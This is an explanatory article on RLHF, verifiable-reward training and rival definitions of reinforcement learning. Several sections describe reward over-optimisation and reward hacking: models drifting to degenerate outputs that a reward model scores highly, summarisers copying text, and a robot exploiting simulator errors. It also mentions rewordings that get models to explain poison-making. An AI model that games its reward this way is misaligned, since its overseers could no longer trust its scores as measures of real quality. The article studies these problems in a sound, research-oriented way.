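# Adversarial training and RLHF: what counts as true reinforcement learning in language-model fine-tuning

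## How language models are fine-tuned with rewards and opponents

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number for how well the action turned out, and changes to score higher next time. Unlike the training data in supervised learning, which contain the right answers, this number, called the reward, only rates the system's output. Reinforcement learning became known for its use in board games, video games and simulated robots. Since about 2019, developers have also used it to fine-tune large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The reward usually comes from a model of human preferences or an automatic check, but in some experiments it comes from a rival network or an opponent in a game.

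### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It generates a passage by repeatedly sampling a token and appending it to the sequence. In pretraining, developers run the model over text from the web, books and code, and adjust its parameters to make the actual next token more probable. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. A model fresh from pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives the example of a model that follows "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the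 web.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y^\star$ for the example answer and $\pi$ for the model's probabilities. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y^\star_t \mid x, y^\star_{<t}),$$

which is the pretraining loss with the prompt's own tokens left out, so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions. Early recipes used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. Lambert now recommends around a million, and other models write most of them. Every token of the example is a target here. If the example answer begins with "Paris", training makes "Paris" more probable, and an equally good answer that begins differently earns nothing.

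### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

A small game can illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile of five, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A program that learns to play is the *agent*. The *state* is the number of stones left at the start of its turn, and an *action* is taking one stone or two. The *transition* is the change to the next state, after the program takes its stones and the opponent replies. The *reward* is 1 for taking the last stone and 0 for any other move. The *policy* is the program's rule for assigning a probability to each action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a whole game, which here is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

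Taking two stones is the only opening that wins against good play. It leaves three, and the program can clear the table whatever the opponent does next. Taking one leaves four, so the opponent can take one more and leave the program with three, which is a losing position. The reward for a good opening arrives only after the program's next move, so the learning method has to divide the credit between the opening that secured the win and the final move that completed it.

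The formal version of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for the probability of each next state, and a reward function $r(s, a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. This holds for the stones, since it makes no difference how the pile came to be three. Given a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of a course of play is the probability of its opening state multiplied, at each move, by the probability that the policy picks that action and the probability, under $P$, that the next state follows. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many versions also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that a reward counts for less the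 later it arrives. The opponent has no symbol of its own. Its behavior is part of $P$, so $P$ changes during training if the opponent also learns.

A contextual bandit is a decision problem with a single step. Suppose a referee showed the program a pile, scored its one move immediately, and then dealt a new random pile regardless of that move. The program would still observe a situation, act and receive a reward, but its actions would not affect what came next, so it would have nothing to plan.

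On-policy data are games that the program plays with its current policy. Records of an older version's games, or of human games, are off-policy, and they may show the results of moves that the current policy rarely makes. Exploration means trying actions whose value is uncertain to learn what they lead to. A program that always took one stone from five would never find out that taking two wins. Exploration can lower performance during learning, and the loss is usually measured by regret, which Belomestny and colleagues describe as the performance lost by using a policy that is still learning instead of the best one from the outset.

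### RLHF step by step

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began outside language modelling. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily write a scoring rule for, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, asked which clip was better, fitted a reward function to the answers, and trained the agent on that function. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it new behaviours.

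Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They used 5,000 comparisons to train it to continue stories in a given style, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) then used RLHF to train GPT-3 to follow a broad range of written instructions. The method used to train the resulting models, called InstructGPT, became standard in the field.

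The process starts with a model that has been through SFT. Developers give it a set of prompts and sample several answers to each, which people then compare. For InstructGPT, they ranked four to nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of four yields six pairs. People compare answers instead of grading them because Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Lambert points out that much of what is called human feedback now comes from other AI models.

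Next comes the reward model. Developers usually take a copy of the language model and add a small final layer, so that it outputs one number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. To connect these numbers with people's choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating strengths from pairwise contests. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ depend only on the gap between the scores:

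$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a difference in points estimates the chance that one player beats the other. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss,

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big),$$

averaged over the comparisons, with $y_c$ now the answer that the person chose and $y_r$ the one that the person rejected. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly large. Only differences count, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself.

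In the last step the reward model grades and the language model trains. Developers draw a prompt from a dataset, sample an answer from the current model, score it, and update the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The language model is now a policy in the sense defined above. The objective has two terms:

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

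This is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this step. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' distributions over answers differ. For a single sampled answer, the penalty is $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$. If training has made an answer eight times as probable as before and $\beta$ is 0.1, the penalty lowers its reward by about 0.2 points.

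The penalty is needed because the reward model is only an approximation, and its scores become unreliable for text unlike the answers it was trained on. Pushing the score up anyway leads to over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure falls. Ziegler and colleagues also used the penalty to keep the text coherent. Their labellers judged only style, so without it the model would have drifted into incoherent text that scored well.

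A KL penalty cannot correct faulty human judgments, however. The same researchers trained summarisers on 60,000 comparisons, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries even to human-written reference summaries, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

### The policy-gradient update

The remaining question is how to change the model's parameters, written $\theta$, so that the expected reward goes up. Ordinary training differentiates the loss with respect to the parameters. Here the reward arrives only after the model has sampled a finished answer, and nobody can differentiate through a random draw, let alone through a person's opinion or a failed software test. Policy-gradient methods get round this with an identity from calculus. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the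 gradient of its logarithm, so for any fixed rule $R$ that scores answers,

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own samples, which one can estimate by sampling. It uses the reward purely as a number, so $R$ can be anything that returns one. In practice developers subtract a baseline $b$, and this gives the basic policy-gradient formula:

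$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient of the logarithm makes answer $y$ more probable. The bracket in front sets how far to move, and whether to move along the gradient or against it. Suppose the model samples four answers to a prompt and they score 3, 1, 1 and −1. With their average, 1, as the baseline, the update makes the first answer more probable and the last less probable, and the middle two have no effect. The baseline does not change the update on average, but it makes the estimate much less noisy.

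The algorithms differ mainly in how they choose the baseline and limit the size of a step. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which early RLHF work used, estimates the baseline with an additional network and limits how much one batch of samples can change any probability. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) sets the baseline to the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, as in the example. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the preference pairs without sampling or a separate reward model.

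The formula averages over answers from the current model, so it requires on-policy data. But Lambert reports that developers commonly take one to four update steps on each batch of answers, and the batch is already slightly out of date after the first step. Reasoning models can write 10,000 to 100,000 tokens per answer, so developers often generate answers on one set of machines while training on another. They correct for the mismatch by weighting tokens according to how much their probability has changed since the model produced them.

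The reward model can become outdated in a similar way when its training data come only from the original model. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by continuing to give the reward model new comparisons during training. Labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time for summaries of online posts, but the new comparisons made no visible difference on the simpler style tasks.

The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a single score for the whole answer adjusts the probability of every token in it. One can therefore describe the same training run as a contextual bandit, where the prompt is the situation and the complete answer is the only action, or as a Markov decision process, where each token is an action and the text so far is the state.

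### Replacing the reward model with a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps this loop but replaces the reward model with an automatic check. Lambert gives the example of a prompt to add up all prime numbers below 20. A short program extracts the final answer from the model's text and compares it with 77. The model receives a reward of 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise, regardless of how it reached that answer. For programming tasks, the check runs the model's code against a set of tests, and some developers give partial credit when the code passes only some of them.

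Exploration becomes a practical concern when rewards are either 0 or 1. If the sampled answers to a problem are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the average and a GRPO-style update vanishes. Many developers therefore keep only the problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Many have also dropped the KL penalty for this kind of training, since an exact check is harder to over-optimise than a fitted reward model. Without the penalty, the model can move further from where it began.

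The name RLVR comes from the 2024 work on Tülu 3, an openly documented model that Lambert helped to build. DeepSeek R1 made the method famous in January 2025. Its developers used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. That share has since grown. In several recipes from 2026, developers train specialist models, each with extensive reinforcement learning in its own field, and then merge their skills into one final model. Kimi K3 used nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 used more than ten. Developers also still use RLHF. R1's last training stage, for instance, combined checked answers with reward models for general preferences.

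Lambert says that RLHF "isn't considered classical RL", but he calls updating a model based on whether its answer is correct "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning".

### What "adversarial" can mean

In adversarial training, someone chooses or trains part of the training loop to make the model's task harder. RLHF and RLVR, as described so far, have no such adversary. The term "adversarial training" covers three rather different arrangements.

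- Worst-case inputs: developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave, such as a rewording that gets it to explain how to make a poison, and then train it to refuse them.
- A discriminator: a second network learns to tell the model's text from text that people wrote, and the model trains to produce text that the discriminator classes as human.
- An opponent in a game: the program in the stones game plays against a copy of itself that is also learning, which is self-play, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo.

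A method can be adversarial, a form of reinforcement learning, or both. Developers who collect worst-case prompts and run SFT on written refusals are doing adversarial training without any reward. Standard RLHF has a reward but no adversary. The stones game, played against a copy of the model that is also learning, has both. It is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, so the task gets harder as the opponent improves.

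Critics, the best known being the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, argue that RLHF is hardly reinforcement learning because its reward is a learned estimate of what people like rather than a real result, such as winning a game. Some reply that RLHF fits the definition because the model samples its own outputs, receives a numerical score for them and is adjusted to score higher. Others reply that the label is little help in predicting how such a model will behave.

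## Competing definitions of reinforcement learning

### A problem and a class of methods

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), the field's standard textbook, defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". In "the most interesting and challenging cases", an action also affects the next situation and, through it, all later rewards. Sutton and Barto name trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two most important distinguishing features of reinforcement learning. But their wording leaves room for one-step problems with an immediate reward, since they tie later consequences only to the harder cases.

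They also warn that the name covers a problem, a class of methods and a field of study, and they blame many confusions on mixing up the problem and the methods. The problem is to behave as well as possible in a Markov decision process whose workings the learner does not fully know, and a reinforcement learning method is any method well suited to solving it. Genetic algorithms can also solve such problems, by running many fixed policies and keeping variations of the best, but the book leaves them out because they do not learn while interacting. So "RLHF is reinforcement learning" can mean that the task can be expressed as maximising a reward, or that the training procedure learns by trial and error, and these two claims need different evidence.

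The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist took the first reading furthest, writing in 2020 that reinforcement learning "is not a technique", only a problem statement. Nostalgebraist considered it almost the most general problem statement possible, because anyone who tries to formalise "doing a task well" without further constraints ends up writing down a reinforcement learning problem. Russell and Norvig similarly remark in their AI textbook that reinforcement learning "might be considered to encompass all of AI".

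OpenAI researchers used RLHF to train a model to summarise posts, and *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) describes the last step as reinforcement learning. In *on learning to summarize*, nostalgebraist (2020) agreed about that step but saw two almost unrelated ideas in the work. The first is fitting a reward model to people's comparisons, which is supervised training on an unusual kind of data. The second is tuning the language model against the reward model's score, which is reinforcement learning and would be the same if the score measured something other than human preference.

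nostalgebraist also objected that OpenAI had chosen to pose the task this way. An annotator who reads "Paris, the capital of Canada" wants the token "Canada" to be less probable, and could simply mark it. Instead the annotator rejects the whole text, and training has to work out which token was at fault. The same human wish becomes a reinforcement learning problem or something close to ordinary token-by-token training, depending on what the annotators record.

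Even SFT fits the wide reading. porby, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, points out that one could in principle run reinforcement learning so that its gradients match those of supervised learning. One way to do it is to take the next token $y^\star$ of an example answer, let the model sample a token $a$, and pay a reward of $1/\pi(y^\star)$ if $a$ is $y^\star$ and nothing otherwise. With the reward held fixed while differentiating, the average policy-gradient update is

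$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[R(a)\,\nabla \log \pi(a)\big] = \pi(y^\star)\cdot\frac{1}{\pi(y^\star)}\cdot\nabla \log \pi(y^\star) = \nabla \log \pi(y^\star),$$

which is the SFT update. If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, one sample in five earns a reward of 5 and the rest earn nothing. SFT gets the same result directly, without the noise of sampling, and porby calls the detour pointless. It also works only for someone who already knows $y^\star$, because otherwise there is no way to compute the reward.

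### Byrnes's three conditions

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes builds that missing knowledge into his definition. He describes a "stereotypical core" of reinforcement learning with three parts:

- (A) The system's outputs can be better or worse.
- (B) Nobody has the ground truth, even afterwards, about what a particular output should ideally have been.
- (C) The system therefore has to explore, and also to exploit, which means favouring actions that have worked.

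Image classifiers and pretrained language models do not meet condition (B), because their training data contain the right label or the actual next token. An exhaustive search of a simple, fully predictable problem does not meet condition (C). Winning board games, controlling a body on rough ground, writing proofs and founding companies usually meet all three conditions.

RLHF easily meets (B), because people only choose which of two answers they prefer, and neither answer has to be ideal. It meets (C) less well, because the model has already been through SFT and the KL penalty keeps it close to where it started. Byrnes nonetheless describes RLHF as part of the reinforcement learning that developers already apply to language models.

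Condition (B) holds only partly for some RLVR tasks. In the earlier example of adding the primes below 20, the checker has the right answer, 77, but not the working. If the model had only to print 77, there would be an ideal output, and SFT could teach it. Condition (B) therefore holds for the reasoning but not for the final line. It holds more fully for programming, where very different programs can pass the same tests.

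### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook, has since shifted his emphasis, arguing with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, that AI must move from human data to data that agents generate by acting. In a footnote to *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) define a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that "learns to achieve a goal by trial and error", adapting its behaviour from experience interacting with its environment. The adaptation can change a network's weights or happen within its context.

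RLHF meets that definition, and the two authors call it a kind of reinforcement learning, "human-centric RL", but they criticize what it leaves out. They argue that human judgments replaced the system's own estimates of long-run value, a strong starting point learned from human data reduced the need to explore, and reasoning in human terms reduced the need for a model of the world. The claim about value is slightly too strong, because PPO trains an additional network to estimate long-run value and uses that estimate as its baseline, though GRPO does without one.

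Silver and Sutton's main distinction is between grounded rewards and human "prejudgement". An expert who rates a cake recipe after reading it is prejudging, while someone who eats the cake and says whether it was tasty is giving a grounded reward, because the report measures an effect of the recipe. Human feedback can therefore count as experience, as long as it comes after the consequences. They argue that a system that learns from prejudgement cannot discover strategies that its raters undervalue.

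Their examples of the alternative include language models. One is AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. Another is DeepSeek's R1. Both learn from their own attempts at problems with checkable results, which puts them close to RLVR.

Sutton was harsher in *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025). He said large language models are about "mimicking people". They learn what a person did in a situation but don't learn the results of their own actions. He argued that predicting the next token is not a goal, because the prediction does not influence the tokens that arrive, and that without a goal nothing makes one answer right and another wrong.

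That describes pretraining and SFT well, but not RLVR. RLVR rewards some answers and not others, and Sutton himself says the right thing to do is whatever gets reward. When Patel raised models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton conceded that in mathematics "they can have a goal to find the proof". He did not think this applied to the physical world, where a learner cannot compute the consequences of its actions and has to observe them. According to Jin's *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (2026), Sutton told reporters in July 2026 that the arrival of AI agents had let the field return to learning from experience.

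Sutton also wants systems that keep learning while in use. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats this as a special setting, in which the best agents never stop learning, and contrasts it with the standard aim of finding a good policy. Sutton's favourite successes include AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, which learned chess, shogi and Go only by playing itself. Its developers finished training it before matching it against other programs, so learning while in use can hardly be a requirement for a method to count as reinforcement learning.

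### How much room the optimiser has

porby doubts that the category matters much. Suppose developers want a simulated two-legged robot to climb a mountain 15 kilometres away. They could reward it only at the summit, or they could reward every placement of a toe along the way. Both are reinforcement learning by the textbook. Yet the robot with detailed rewards will end up walking much as its designers intended, while a robot that somehow succeeded on the summit reward alone might have exploited an error in the simulator to launch itself across the landscape. For porby the relevant question is "how much space the optimizer has to roam".

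In practice that space has limits. A robot that moves at random will almost never reach the summit and receive a reward to learn from. Methods that work with rare rewards rely on a lot of structure, such as a good model of the world. porby gives the example of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game and plans with it. MuZero is free to find strategies that no human plays, and porby thinks RLHF as currently applied has much less freedom. Byrnes replied that an optimiser can have enough structure to work and still surprise its makers, since nobody can work out MuZero's chess strategies from its source code, and porby did not disagree.

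In the same exchange, the researcher John Wentworth said that he does not consider model-based reinforcement learning, in which the system plans with a model of its environment, to be reinforcement learning at all. He argued that including it makes the term so broad that it is nearly useless. This is a minority usage. Sutton and Barto say that modern reinforcement learning ranges from simple trial and error to deliberate planning, and Byrnes treats model-based methods as a central part of the field. In his reply to Silver and Sutton, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes wrote that the agents they propose are in many ways more like MuZero than like language models.

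### The definitions applied to four cases

The table shows whether four training methods count as reinforcement learning under each definition. "Inferred" marks an answer that follows from the definition but that its proponents have not stated for that method.

| Definition | SFT | RLHF | RLVR | AlphaZero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sutton and Barto: trial and error for a reward | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
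| nostalgebraist: a problem statement | Can be posed as one (inferred) | Yes, for the tuning step | Yes (inferred) | Yes (inferred) |
| Byrnes: three conditions | No (inferred) | Yes, with little exploration (inferred) | Yes, for the working (inferred) | Yes |
| Silver and Sutton: learning from experience | No (inferred) | Yes, but without grounded rewards | Yes, in mathematics | Yes |
| Wentworth: nothing model-based | No (inferred) | Not excluded (inferred) | Not excluded (inferred) | No (inferred) |
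| porby: room for the optimiser | Very little (inferred) | Little | More than RLHF (inferred) | More than RLHF (inferred) |

None of these definitions excludes RLHF. Even Silver and Sutton, who are the most critical of it, use the name and object to the kind of reward. Someone who says that RLHF is barely reinforcement learning is therefore better understood as ranking it low within the category, and should say by what measure.

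Wentworth's rule excludes model-based methods, and therefore AlphaZero, which uses the rules of the game to look ahead through possible moves. RLHF can still count as reinforcement learning under this rule because it updates the policy from sampled answers without planning. This reverses Karpathy's contrast, which treats AlphaGo as real reinforcement learning and RLHF as a lesser form.

None of the definitions in the table mentions an opponent. AlphaZero qualifies as reinforcement learning because it learns from winning and losing, and it would still qualify if it learned against a fixed chess program. AlphaZero and RLHF differ in the source of the reward, the length of the task and the presence of an adversary, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters.

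### Whether a wide definition says anything

Calling RLHF reinforcement learning is uninformative if the term covers everything, and some definitions are nearly that broad. *Clarifying RL*, an essay on how loosely the term is used, notes that "act, learn, repeat" describes any machine learning system that its owners keep updating, such as a news feed. *Three seasons of RL* describes a view of reinforcement learning as a framework that covers all deployed machine learning.

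A broad definition can still be useful for some purposes. *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* seeks a single term for all learning from concrete feedback, including prediction accuracy as well as game scores, because existing techniques work best with such feedback. "Reinforcement learning" could be that term under Sutton and Barto's definition if "actions" included cognitive ones, such as updating a representation. This usage includes SFT, which does no harm in a discussion of where concrete feedback is available.

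The textbook definition of reinforcement learning is too wide for this dispute when read as a definition of problems, but as a definition of methods it still separates SFT from RLHF and RLVR. Even the SFT update can be rewritten as reinforcement learning, so showing that a task can be posed that way establishes almost nothing. The rewriting, however, requires the right token in advance. Without example answers, SFT cannot start, while RLHF and RLVR can go on sampling answers and scoring them. Saying that a system learned by a reinforcement learning method is therefore informative.

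Porby wants a definition of reinforcement learning that helps predict what the trained system will be like. Defining it as learning by trial and error doesn't do this, because a robot rewarded for every step and a robot rewarded only at the summit both fit the definition. To tell them apart, one has to look at the reward, the starting point and the limits on the search.

### Five tests

The definitions can be broken up into five questions, each of which a training method can pass or fail separately.

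1. *Is the output scored, not shown?* SFT fails this test, and RLHF and RLVR pass it. DPO falls in between, since it shows the model two answers along with the information that people preferred one of them.
2. *Does the learner generate its own data?* Jason Wei, in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, advises imitation only until a model succeeds some of the time, and learning from its own attempts after that, because its strengths differ from those of people. Offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed record of actions and rewards, fails here and carries the name anyway.
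3. *Do actions have later consequences?* They do in the stones game, but not in its single-move version, the contextual bandit.
4. *Does information come from outside the model?* Running a program against tests can reveal an error that the model did not know about. A reward model carries information from the people who compared answers, but it takes in nothing new once its training ends.
5. *Can the result surpass its teachers?* AlphaZero found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. By Silver and Sutton's argument, a model that learns only from raters' prejudgements cannot find strategies that the raters fail to appreciate.

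A method that passes the first two questions counts as trial-and-error learning in the textbook's sense. The question about later consequences separates the textbook's harder cases from its simple ones. The question about outside information is close to what Silver and Sutton mean by grounding, but it is less strict, because a rater's opinion also comes from outside. Only experiments can settle the fifth question, whether the learner surpasses its teacher, because it concerns the result of training rather than the procedure. For example, a badly tuned program can learn the stones game entirely by trial and error and still lose to the person who wrote it.

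## Where the reward comes from: human preferences or a check of the result

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, wrote on X that RLHF is "just barely RL". He compared it with AlphaGo, which played Go against itself until it could beat the best human players. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher says that ChatGPT's "secret ingredient" may be holding back LLM capabilities*, Karpathy calls this "real RL" because the program trained to maximise its wins. He asked what would have happened if AlphaGo's developers had used RLHF instead.

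### AlphaGo with human ratings

In Karpathy's thought experiment, people look at two board positions and choose the one they like better. About 100,000 of these choices train a reward model, and AlphaGo learns to play moves that lead to positions the model scores highly. The training doesn't depend on who wins. Karpathy calls the reward model a "vibe check" and doesn't expect the method to produce anything interesting in Go, for two reasons.

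Karpathy sees two problems with training a game-playing program on a reward model that scores positions by human preference. The first is that the score is only a proxy for winning, since people may like the look of a losing position. He thinks the second is much worse. The reward model is a large neural network, and some positions unlike anything in its training data will get a very high score by chance. Training soon leads the program to these positions.

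Karpathy sees the same thing in language models. After too much training, a chatbot may start to answer many prompts with "The the the the the" because the reward model happens to score that highly. Developers can add such answers to the reward model's training data, but further training turns up others, so they have to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Karpathy wrote that "you can't even run RLHF for too long" in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog.

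Misleading ratings and blind spots in the reward model need different remedies. Using stronger players as raters would make the ratings less misleading, but the reward model would still have blind spots. Collecting more comparisons would reduce the blind spots, but the reward model would also reproduce the raters' mistakes more faithfully. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained copied whole sentences because labellers liked copying, which is a problem of misleading ratings. The output "the the the" is the result of a blind spot in the reward model.

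Karpathy still considers RLHF useful. His favourite reason is that picking the best of several answers is often much easier than writing one. An average labeller would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips as an SFT example, but could pick a good one from a few candidates. He also thought nobody had yet convincingly run "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale, because it is hard to define an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke.

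The Go analogy fits some of these tasks better than others. The rules of Go determine who won, regardless of what spectators think. The only result of a joke is how people react to it, so a listener's opinion is close to the real reward. A summary can read well and still be wrong, so the complaint about proxies is much stronger for summaries than for jokes. The complaint about blind spots applies to both, because the language model trains on the reward model's scores, not on people's actual reactions.

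### Measuring over-optimisation

Two years earlier, Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI had measured the blind-spot problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They trained language models on a reward model's score and tracked the quality of the answers. Asking people to judge quality at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a separate large reward model in place of human judges.

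The researchers treated the score from this 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. They fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels. Then they used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model on the score from one of these smaller models. The gold score at first rose along with the smaller model's score, but later fell while the smaller model's score kept rising.

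They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model. For reinforcement learning, this curve fitted well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R(d)$ is the gain in gold score over the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The derivative is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so the peak lies where

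$$\log d = \frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1,$$

and the gain at the peak is $\beta d$.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, chosen for illustration, the gain peaks at 1.36 when $d = e \approx 2.72$, a KL divergence of about 7.4. If training continues, the gain falls to 1.23 at a divergence of 16 and 0.62 at 36, and at about 55 the model is no better than when it started. In the experiments, larger reward models had a lower $\beta$ and nearly the same $\alpha$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.4 in the example moves the peak to a divergence of about 20 and raises it to 1.79, so a better reward model allows more training and gives a better result.

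Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. Suppose its score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. A gain on the reward model's score then brings, on average, a real gain of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

times that size. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. That is disappointing, but the gold score would never go down. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to answers that lie outside the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout that data, so the reward model goes on rewarding length well past the point where it helps. This matches Karpathy's second reason, although the average gold score in these runs declined smoothly and did not suddenly collapse.

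The experiment does not test his first reason. It treats the gold model as right by definition, so nothing in it corresponds to a person who prefers a losing position. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

In the researchers' runs, a KL penalty worked like stopping early. It limited how far the model moved, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without it. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. They also found over-optimisation without reinforcement learning, in best-of-$n$ sampling. In this method, a model writes $n$ answers and the developers keep the one with the highest score, without updating the model. The gold score followed a similar curve, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$. The researchers chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

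### Measurements since 2022

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 study of DPO and related methods, uses GPT-4's judgments as the ground truth and finds that the formula of Gao and colleagues fits these methods too. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

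The safe distance from the starting point also differs between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports results for Pythia, a family of open models, trained with an objective that has no reference model. The versions with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters moved steadily away from their starting points without immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter version over-optimised severely at a similar KL divergence.

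Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They fitted smaller reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labeled by a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. The best gold score reachable with such a reward model grew extremely slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons.

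To see why in a simple model, suppose the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $n$ independent draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, so learning everything they contain could improve quality by only about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$. Limiting the KL divergence to $K$ also limits the gain, to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, and the lower limit applies. The two limits are equal at $K = \log 2M$, so raising $K$ much further brings no gain and risks over-optimisation.

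For Karpathy's 100,000 comparisons, $\log 2M$ is about 12. Collecting a hundred times as many would raise the ceiling by only 17%. This extrapolates from chatbot answers to Go, but it suggests that his imaginary AlphaGo would stay weak even with a very large rater budget.

The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$ with the smallest reward models, and slightly better with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training one, and they have not tested the rule with human raters.

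The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before scoring are more accurate than simpler ones on held-out comparisons, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a language model trains on their scores.

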